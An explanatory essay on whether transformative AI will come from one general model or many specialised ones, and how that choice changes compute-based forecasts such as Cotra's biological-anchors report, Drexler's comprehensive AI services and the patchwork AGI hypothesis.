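# Transformative AI as many specialised models, and what that does to compute-based forecasts

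## What would it mean for transformative AI to be many models rather than one?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was deciding in 2016 how much to spend on reducing the risks of AI. Many forecasters predict when such AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train one sufficiently capable model, then working out when somebody could afford it. But the change might come instead from many specialised models, for protein structures, chip design, software and so on, which together transform the economy. A date based on the cost of training a single model could then be much too early or much too late, and it is not obvious which.

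### A definition by effect

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the change. They could do the work that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, for about what people cost. Or some application of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become powerful enough to be the main driver of the change.

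None of these alternatives specifies a number of programs, but they differ in how many kinds of work the AI has to do. Taking over jobs that account for half of the world's wages means handling bookkeeping, driving and teaching, whereas a leap in surveillance might need only a few models that interpret video and text.

Older terms are stricter than "transformative AI". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain. Both terms describe one machine, and in principle you could test a single program against either. Karnofsky wanted a looser term that would include even AI whose impact came from a few fields in which it outperformed people.

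The definition allows many means but requires a very large result. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that readers tend to confuse the term with a "4th industrial revolution" and so imagine something much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any that came from the Black Death or the two world wars. A collection of specialised tools that made drug discovery somewhat cheaper would be useful and profitable, but its effect would be far too small to count as transformative.

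Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of the kind described above, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives Cotra's threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year. The two figures are close enough, given how rough the concept is.

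Cotra's wording in that interview, "a software program or set of software programs", was deliberately vague. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to name what they cared about without first settling whether it would be one unified program or something more spread out, as the Industrial Revolution was. The forecast needed something more concrete, so Cotra used a stand-in, usually called a transformative model, which is a single trained model that would be transformative if many copies of it were in use. Cotra did not claim that transformative AI would arrive in this form. Cotra told Filan that one reason it might come sooner was that developers might train a collection of different specialised models that were transformative together before any single model was.

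### Training, running and the forecast

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. Karnofsky's guide for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses speech recognition as an example. The model receives a recording, guesses the words and then receives the right answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar guesses more accurate. After millions of rounds, which cost money to run, the model transcribes reliably without anyone having to write down the rules of speech.

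Today's large models are trained in stages. In the first, pre-training, developers expose a model to an enormous and varied body of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet refined for use. To refine it, developers may fine-tune it, training it further on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this second stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

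The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. According to Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. 10^26 is a thousand times GPT-3's figure, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

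Running compute is the arithmetic a trained model does when it is used, and is naturally measured as a rate, in FLOP per second. It is easy to confuse with training compute because the names are similar. A model that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of continuous work, around a tenth of what it took to train GPT-3. Running a million copies multiplies the running compute by a million but leaves the training compute unchanged, because the developer trained the model only once.

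A compute-anchored forecast uses these quantities to estimate a date. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the method in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. The forecaster first estimates how much training compute a transformative model would need, then uses trends in computing prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford that much. Combining the trends gives the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation a developer can buy multiplied by how much each unit achieves.

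Suppose, purely for illustration, that a transformative model needs 10^29 FLOP and that the largest training run anyone can afford today is 10^26. The gap is a factor of 1,000, and the waiting time is

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that looks back at Cotra's report, gives two growth rates for this calculation. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in 5.4 years. Later data from Epoch AI put the actual rate at 10.7 times a year, which cuts the wait to 2.9 years. A thousandfold gap is also plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, before any gain in efficiency.

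The growth rate makes a large difference, but the calculation also needs a target, which in this example is the training compute of one model. Without such a model, there is no obvious number to use instead.

### General and specialised models

Developers train a general model on broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated kinds of work. Claude and GPT-3 are general models. A specialised model serves one field or one kind of task, either because its developers trained it only for that or because they adapted a broader model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is the standard example.

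The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is not clear-cut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes AlphaFold 3 in a table of general-purpose AI, on the grounds that a model trained to predict protein structure is also good for predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind and designing certain peptides. The report reserves "narrow AI" for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. That distinction is defensible for someone worried about misuse, but classifying models by field of work seems more useful for forecasting economic change. AlphaFold 3 can do many tasks involving molecules but can't work on contracts or tax returns, so an economy that ran on such models would need a great many of them.

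### Three versions of the many-models idea

A team developing a new drug needs the structure of a target protein, a good guess at where a small molecule might bind to it, and code to analyse the laboratory data. The team also has to read a few thousand papers to find out what others have tried, and plan the clinical trial, including how many patients to enrol, which doses to give and what will count as success. The engineer Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, has long championed the idea that many models might share such work. That idea can mean at least three things.

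(a) Developers might train a narrow model for each job from scratch, with no training shared between them. The protein model would learn from known structures, the coding model from code, the reading model from papers and the planning model from the records of past trials. The reading and planning models would both have to learn English and a good deal of medicine, so some training would be duplicated. A person or another program would also have to translate results between models. For example, the planning model can't use a predicted binding site until it has been turned into a statement about doses and side effects.

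(b) Developers might train one base model and make the four specialists from it by further training. This is common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. In the drug project, this approach suits reading, coding and trial planning well, because all three draw on language and general knowledge that the base model already has. It suits protein structure less well, because knowing English helps little in predicting the coordinates of atoms. AlphaFold, for example, was not built from a language model.

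(c) A general model might do most of the project and call on specialised models and tools for the rest. It would read the papers, write the code and draft the trial plan. When it needed a protein's structure, it would send the sequence to AlphaFold and use the result. Assigning parts of a job to different models and tools and combining the results is called orchestration. Simple forms already exist. AI agents are models that software engineers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window.

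Biologists use both language models and specialised models. In 2026, 17% of biology preprints acknowledged the use of a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools like AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These counts don't show how the tools were used together, if they were. A general model could have called AlphaFold, or a researcher could have used each tool separately, and the two kinds of tool may mostly appear in different papers.

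The three versions distribute training compute differently. Narrow models trained from scratch spread it over many separate runs, none of which has to be large. Specialists made from a base model still depend on one large pre-training run, with smaller amounts of compute added on top. If a general model handles most tasks itself and only occasionally calls a tool, nearly all of the compute may go into training that model, and the forecaster's original picture mostly holds. An argument that narrow models trained from scratch need little compute therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuned ones, and the success of general models with tools is little evidence of whether anyone could do without the general model.

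The "smaller amounts on top" may not be very small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates training after the base model as only moderately compute-intensive, but it also attributes a growing share of recent improvements to that later training and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to larger models alone. The more of a specialist's ability comes from its own further training, the less a forecaster can learn from the base model's training compute.

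### Copies are not specialists

A company that uses a million copies of a general model as workers still has only one model. The copies have identical weights, and the developer paid for one training run. Two copies can look like specialists if one is instructed to review the literature and the other to write code, but either could do the other's job if its instructions were changed.

This is the situation that Cotra's stand-in describes, a single model "replicated everywhere, used everywhere". Evidence against the one-model assumption would be weights that differ because the training differed. News that thousands of AI agents work in banks, laboratories and law firms is not such evidence, because the agents could all be copies of one model. If the drug project used four copies of a general model with four sets of instructions, the forecast would still apply. If it used four narrow models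 trained from scratch, the forecast would no longer have its central number. Four fine-tuned versions of one base model would fall between these cases, depending on how much extra training each needed.

People who accept the distinction still disagree about how much it matters. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that transformative effects need not come from a single model, but considers the single-model assumption arguably a good proxy even when they come from several. Karnofsky gives more weight to the possibility of many models. He suggests that as AI becomes a bigger part of the economy, companies may customise more and more systems for particular tasks, and someone may eventually be able to combine them to do something as hard as automating science, without paying for one extremely expensive training run.

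This raises the questions of how likely such a world is and how to count its compute if it is likely. The counting method changes the forecast date. Suppose a hundred specialised models are transformative together and each took 10^26 FLOP to train. A forecaster could use the largest single run, 10^26 FLOP, or the sum of all the runs, 10^28 FLOP. Those figures are about two years apart at the faster of the two growth rates above, and more than three and a half years apart at the slower one.

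## Why might advanced AI arrive as many specialised systems, and why might it not?

### General intelligence as a set of services

In 2019 most writers on superintelligence imagined a single artificial mind that pursues its own goals and improves itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out an alternative called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service performs a bounded task for someone, with limited resources, and does nothing else. In Drexler's example, a translation system could become better than any human translator without acquiring plans of its own. It might also need to know a great deal, because you can't translate a contract well without knowing some law. Drexler accepts this and limits what a service does rather than what it knows. A specialised service could therefore still be a large model that took a lot of compute to train.

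Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. People learn on the job, but a translation program doesn't have to, because its developers can train a better version elsewhere and release that. Development also consists of tasks, and as AI takes over more of them, AI technology could improve at an accelerating rate without any program rewriting itself.

A collection of specialised services can produce a service for almost any task, even though none of them can do everything, because one of the services on offer is the development of new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. One service works out what the hospital is asking for, another suggests ways to build it, and others develop the scheduler, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. All these jobs are on a list of Drexler's that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How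 Lumpy AI Services?* (2019).

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, accepts much of this. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he is sympathetic to the claim that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system can do nearly all of them. A program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. This is a large concession for forecasts of transformative AI, because the term is defined only by AI's effects. Programs that took over most cognitively difficult jobs would probably qualify, even if a single general system overtook them later.

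Ngo's main doubt is whether hard tasks can be split into parts. Writing the comments required Ngo to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. Ngo allows that a capable system might have internal parts, but expects parts shaped freely by training to outcompete parts whose roles people have specified.

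Rohin Shah, another AI researcher whom Hanson quotes, draws a similar lesson from computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end (as one piece, from raw input to final output) beat more structured ones. Shah expects services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less compute. He then expects a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks.

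Drexler sees no conflict between services and end-to-end training. Developers can train a translator as one piece and then combine it with other services, which he thinks is the best way to build broad abilities. This view doesn't settle how large each service should be. Ngo's example of writing an essay now counts against dividing work into small pieces, because one language model can both read the sources and write the essay.

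### Generality as a specialised role

Drexler has since revised this picture in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). He admits that in 2019, when his report came out shortly before GPT-2, he had no idea how strong and general language models might become. The new picture still includes large general models, but they specialise in coordination. They interpret the user's request, keep track of the context and hand detailed work to smaller models, much as an aircraft manufacturer hands work to its suppliers.

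The argument for many specialised systems starts from the structure of knowledge, which Drexler describes as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised fields, each with its own core and branches. A single model that held all this knowledge would be extremely expensive, while the budget for one large model could pay for a great many small ones.

Drexler also gives two reasons why companies have built few specialised models so far. A good cardiology model needs someone to choose its training data, judge its outputs and recognise its limits, and the people with that expertise work in hospitals rather than AI companies. Someone also has to pick the right model for each request and carry context between models. Companies avoided both problems by scaling up general models. Drexler expects AI assistance to make both problems easier to solve, and concludes that timelines based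 on scaling one model are likely to be badly wrong.

The evidence in the essay is thin. Its figures on industry adoption come from a note that Claude wrote, which Drexler says he didn't verify and tells readers not to cite. A better example is Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. But Biomni looks more like a general model with many tools than like many models sharing the work, because only some of the packages contain trained models.

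The revised picture is also closer to the one-model forecast than the old picture. An orchestrator that can divide up any request has to understand every kind of request, and training such a model may take the large amount of compute that the forecasts try to estimate. Drexler thinks an orchestrator needs to know what to ask rather than the answers. If so, training it might take much less compute than training a model that does all the work itself.

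Matthew Barnett (2023) raises a related objection in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, that the 2019 report left out base models. Training a model from scratch for each task made sense when budgets were tiny, but it is very wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 FLOP. In Barnett's example, if automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the rest slowly. If $999 billion instead bought a general model that could learn any task for another $1 billion, automating a hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion rather than $100 trillion, and almost every task would become affordable soon after the first.

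Barnett made these numbers up, but they show why the shared core matters. The shared core is the knowledge and skill that every specialised model in a set would need. If it accounts for most of the cost, developers have to pay most of the total before the first specialised model works.

Barnett still expects specialised models, because general ones cost more to run. A company that only needs translations can adapt a base model and shrink it until it is just good enough, while an AI chief executive might need to be as general as possible. Nearly all of the many resulting models would derive from a few base models, so a forecast based on the cost of a base model would still work fairly well.

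Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this weakens Drexler's view. One pointed out that the field had ended up with three big laboratories and three big models. Another remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, so a concentrated industry doesn't necessarily contradict his view.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

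General ability might also emerge without anyone setting out to build it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, even though no single agent is general. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A takes the request and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A summarises the results.

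The economic case for specialised systems is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a custom model might still cost slightly less. This demand creates a market of specialised models, and shared communication standards let agents find and use one another. The network of agents could grow very quickly if the cost of connecting them falls almost to zero, but if that cost stays high, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives late.

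Part of this case rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning isn't feasible because the necessary knowledge is scattered across the economy. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI calls for a reappraisal of this view, because AI can codify local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more information. They are writing about who should control decisions, and a central planner could still use many specialised models. But if one system can absorb what cardiologists know, cardiologists have less reason to build their own model.

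A more basic difficulty for forecasters is that the agents in a patchwork don't have to be different models. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents can also get complementary skills from different tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that steers its work). They even see an advantage in the possibility that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies would be easier to coordinate. If agents A to D were such copies, the one-model forecast would still apply.

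Nobody would announce the arrival of a patchwork AGI, so observers would have to recognise it from what it does. One proposed test is whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange a lot of information. The change might be sudden if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator. It might also be gradual, and trends would then be more informative than a threshold. A network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs would still qualify in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives.

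The requirement that no member can do the task alone gets harder to meet as individual models improve. Once one agent can write the whole financial report, a finished report is no longer evidence of a collective ability. Tomašev and colleagues argued that single models have patchy skills, partly because most could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. That part of their evidence is out of date, since by late 2026 models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their skills may still be patchy.

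### Would specialists do better work?

The economic case for specialised systems requires only that they be cheaper than general ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that they are also better. It says the same AI shouldn't fold both our proteins and our laundry, because any capacity a model uses for laundry is unavailable for proteins. Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, an effect known as negative transfer. The paper's main example of what concentrating on a single problem can achieve is AlphaFold.

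They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field, so they don't mean that engineers should build expert knowledge into their systems by hand. On this view, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but the model will still benefit from specialising in proteins.

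Goldfeder and colleagues draw some support from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. This is weak evidence about the economy, which contains only a tiny and very unusual selection of those problems. Most jobs share language, arithmetic and common sense. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Contract law and tax law share a lot of structure, unlike proteins and laundry, which share almost none.

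Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to a related claim, that human intelligence isn't really general. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Even if they're right, that fraction includes nearly all paid work, so a model that could handle those problems would be general enough to transform the economy.

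Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly learn any useful task, rather than a fixed set of narrow tools, and they would measure progress by how fast it learns. Such a system would have to carry a lot of generic knowledge from one task to the next, so it would be rather similar to what the critics of services expect.

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical case for specialists. One result, which it calls the average trap, can be illustrated with a model that has a single weight, w. Suppose the model's errors on two equally common tasks are w² and (w − 2)². Two specialists, one with w = 0 and the other with w = 2, would each make no errors on its own task. A single shared model does best on average at w = 1, where its error is 1 on both tasks. With many weights, the penalty for sharing grows with the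 squared distance between the shared weights and the best weights for each task.

The penalty comes from having too few weights, whereas large networks have billions. A model with two weights and a way to distinguish the tasks can use one weight for each and avoid the penalty.

Their other main result is about data. Suppose the inputs to the general model vary along D dimensions, and the inputs to each specialist along a smaller number, d. With N training examples, the general model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), and a specialist's to N^(−1/d). If D is 20 and d is 5, halving the error takes about a million times as much data (2^20) for the general model, but only 32 times as much (2^5) for the specialists. The gap is this large because the derivation assumes that each specialist can use the structure of its own task, while the general model has to learn the whole space as if it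 had no structure. Real general models do find structure, so the result is weak evidence about how they would compare.

Liao and colleagues also account for tasks being sent to the wrong specialist. If a neural network does the routing, their bound on its error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists, for a fixed amount of routing data. They infer that there is a best number of specialists, large enough for useful specialisation but not so large that routing mistakes dominate. However, in the formula as they write it, the term for the specialists' own errors also rises with their number, so more specialists help only if dividing the work more finely makes each task sufficiently simpler.

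*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes a different argument, that varied groups are better at discovery because they explore more possible solutions and are less likely to settle on one too early. Some members can also be cautious while others take risks, and a single researcher would find it hard to do both. The paper's example is peptic ulcers, which most researchers once blamed on stomach acid. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Copies of a single model might all have dropped the bacterial explanation at that point, but a few dissenting researchers kept pursuing it and eventually turned out to be right.

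Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a mixture-of-experts model as many systems, because its parts are trained together and so share the same blind spots. In such a model, a router inside a single network sends each input to some of the parts. They also think it isn't enough for a model to criticise its own answers. But they accept, as one form of diversity, copies of a model with different instructions, such as one told to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist, although those copies would also share blind spots.

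Only agents with different training data or architectures would avoid this problem, and they could all be general models. General models from three rival companies might supply much of the needed diversity. In that case the compute would go into a few very large training runs rather than hundreds of small ones. The argument also applies much more to research than to bookkeeping, because bookkeeping doesn't require bold hypotheses.

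### The pull towards one system

People use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. Ngo argues that if many services turn out to need similar faculties, unifying those services in a single system would probably be more efficient. This would be even more efficient if the system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

Developers can automate a new job by training a system for that task or by using one that generalises from what it has already learned. Drexler's service-building service can take the first approach wherever data is plentiful, as it is for translation. Running a company for ten years provides very few examples to learn from, so the second approach looks more promising for that job. But people have overestimated the need for generality before. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later write-up, Ngo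 starts from the observation that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected.

Ngo also asks what would combine the services. Combining them for an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world, and probably the ability to carry out long plans, so the system overseeing them may itself have to be general. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about whether such work can be divided.

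Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows you a route and leaves the driving to you. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that having people approve every step slows everything down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast, so a competitor who removes the overseer will win.

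Gwern adds that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to use outside software. It can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so given enough data it should perform at least as well as a tool.

This is a good reason to doubt that humans will stay closely involved in a services economy, but a weaker reason to expect a single model, because an agent doesn't have to be general. A trading agent can be autonomous even if it can only trade, and an agent that is good at using outside software might also be good at coordinating specialised models.

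Shah and a commenter discussed whether the discovery of one very powerful learning algorithm would stop AI from arriving as many separate services. The commenter thought not, since developers could use the same algorithm in every service without making any of them more like an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that somebody would build a general agent anyway, because it would bring large economic benefits that services had not yet captured. There would be less to gain from a general agent if services were already doing most of the profitable work when the algorithm was discovered. Language models are a partial test. One basic training recipe produced models that work in many fields, and companies sold them first as bounded services and then increasingly as agents.

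Hanson thinks the critics underrate what economists know about firm size. Most scholars today don't think unregulated capitalism would end with the few enormous firms that Marx and Engels expected. A firm tends to make whatever it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and it does better to buy the rest. Without such reasons to be large, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson applies this to AI by asking how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency would be lost by dividing a large set of them among separate services. He also rejects the idea that future systems will have little internal structure just because today's networks seem to have less than older software did.

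The analogy is useful, but it doesn't clearly favour Drexler. Ngo's example, a half-formed impression of somebody else's theory, would be hard to specify in a contract, which is a reason to keep the work in one place. Barnett argues that an expensive base model would be one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. Human economies specialise partly because every new doctor needs years of training and nobody has time to train as a lawyer and an engineer as well, whereas copies of a general model need no such training.

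### Questions of fact

Much of this disagreement depends on things researchers can measure, such as transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of work improves a model's performance on another, and when it makes that performance worse. Barnett's example assumes that nearly everything transfers, while Goldfeder and colleagues expect unrelated tasks to interfere with each other. The amount of transfer could easily be different for law than for proteins.

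How hard it is for specialised systems to coordinate also matters. Ngo thinks important information gets lost when separate services have to share a task, but Drexler thinks AI will make the handovers easy. Settling this would require knowing how often groups of models fail at jobs a single model can do, and whether they fail more often as the group grows.

The full cost of a specialised model includes the data, the experts' time and the expense of running it. A hospital will pay for its own cardiology model only if that model is cheaper or better than the general model it can already rent, and the general model may have improved by the time the hospital's is ready.

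## Why do compute forecasts assume a single model?

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI would transform the economy, whether as one program or many. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) answered the narrower question of when a developer will be able to afford the compute to train a single transformative model.

Compute forecasts assume a single model for practical reasons. As Epoch AI explains, developers in 2020 were already building their best systems by training big models, so forecasters didn't have to guess at an unfamiliar method. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. And training one giant model is a brute-force approach, so the resulting date is a "soft upper bound", because transformative AI should arrive sooner if another method needs less compute. Training a set of specialised models could be such a method, provided the whole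 set needed less compute than the giant model.

Assuming a single model also gave Cotra a benchmark for its size. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described a virtual worker who could do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. Such a worker would be enough to transform the economy, though perhaps more than necessary. The human brain is a natural guide to how big that model might be, but there is no equally obvious guide for a hundred models of different sizes.

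### The formula

Most of the report's weight rests on one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. When reading, a person processes three or four words in a second. Cotra's central estimate for F is 10^16, ten times the estimate for the human brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than what evolution produced.

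H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets useful feedback almost immediately, while one that writes novels might work for subjective years before a reader judges the result.

The part in brackets is the number of training examples, each one horizon long. P is the number of parameters, or weights, and Cotra's central estimate is about 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how data needs grow with model size. Cotra uses values of about 1,700 and 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the number of examples by 1.74. A bigger model therefore needs more compute, both because each second of training takes more arithmetic and because the training takes more seconds.

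With these values the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. If each lasts 32 subjective seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra worked with a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, and the resulting median for short horizons is lower, at about 10^31. The report gives three versions of the estimate:

| Horizon | Range (subjective time) | Middle of range | Median training compute | Probability |
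|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

The other 35% is split between estimates based on the computation in one human lifetime, the size of the human genome or the computation in all of animal evolution, and a 10% chance that none of these is enough.

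Cotra calls horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty. The medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take more than twelve years to grow that much at a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate Cotra's inputs implied.

### Why one model would have to learn like a person

The single-model assumption matters most in the choice between these horizons. Cotra argues that a model that is transformative on its own would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

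To count as transformative, a model released in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. Cotra sees two ways it could do this. It could take over such a wide range of jobs that large parts of the economy sped up almost at once, which would require it to pick up unfamiliar jobs as a new employee does. Or it could accelerate research on some other powerful technology far more than tenfold, which would require it to master the field with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Either way, it would have to handle a lot that its training data didn't cover.

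Ordinary training is very inefficient. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals need a few. GPT-3 read about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language. The usual training algorithm makes the same kind of small adjustment after every example, whereas a person can work out what a particular mistake implies. Researchers had used that algorithm for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon write one that learns as well as people do.

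Cotra expected developers to rely on meta-learning instead, in which slow, ordinary training produces a model that has its own, faster way of learning. For this training, developers have to see which of two similar models learns better, and that may take a long time. Evolution probably selected animals for their ability to learn, over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra takes this as a reason to expect a horizon of similar length, which leads to the 10^38 estimate.

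The first step of this argument is much weaker if there are many models. A bookkeeping model doesn't have to be able to learn molecular biology, because developers can train another model for that. But specialisation helps less with research, where new ideas keep appearing and somebody has to learn them quickly. It is also unclear who would develop the new models. If AI services do it, as Drexler proposed, those services may themselves need the ability to learn unfamiliar subjects.

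Even a single model might get by with shorter horizons. Cotra lists several reasons:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework.
- A long decision may consist of short steps of reasoning that a model can learn one at a time.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
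- The long-term part of a task may be simple. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

How much these help depends on how many long examples remain. If 1% of the examples must last a year, the average example lasts more than three and a half days, however short the others are. Cotra also tried a version in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra was very uncertain about the right horizon length but gave medium horizons the most weight, because the reasons listed above could plausibly shorten a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

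### What short-horizon models could do

In the same report, Cotra was fairly optimistic about models that could never transform the economy alone. She thought networks trained on short-horizon problems, with methods close to those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work.

The main example is answering customer service calls. Developers would first train a language model on a large amount of general internet text, then on transcripts of real calls. They would then connect it to live calls, with a person ready to step in, and keep improving it using ratings from customers or supervisors. The horizon would be at most a few minutes, and probably much less, because most of the difficulty is in producing sensible English and most replies don't depend on how the call will end.

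Cotra's other candidates include routine coding, the work of personal and research assistants, and repetitive factory jobs like painting and folding. All of these break up into short, similar tasks that developers can simulate or collect examples of. Parts of law, medicine and venture capital might follow, with horizons of hours or days. For example, a model could be very good at deciding whether to invest in a company without being able to maintain a business relationship for years.

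These models are only partly independent. The call-centre model is first trained on general text, and so was TabNine, a 2019 coding tool whose developers trained GPT-2 further on about two million files of code. Cotra's specialists are therefore mostly adapted from base models and share part of their training compute.

The 5% figure is also both a lower limit and a guess. Cotra claims only that a large enough model could learn the work, not that training one would be practical or profitable. A forecast based on many models would need an estimate of how much the figure rises as developers add specialists, which Cotra had no reason to make for a forecast about one model.

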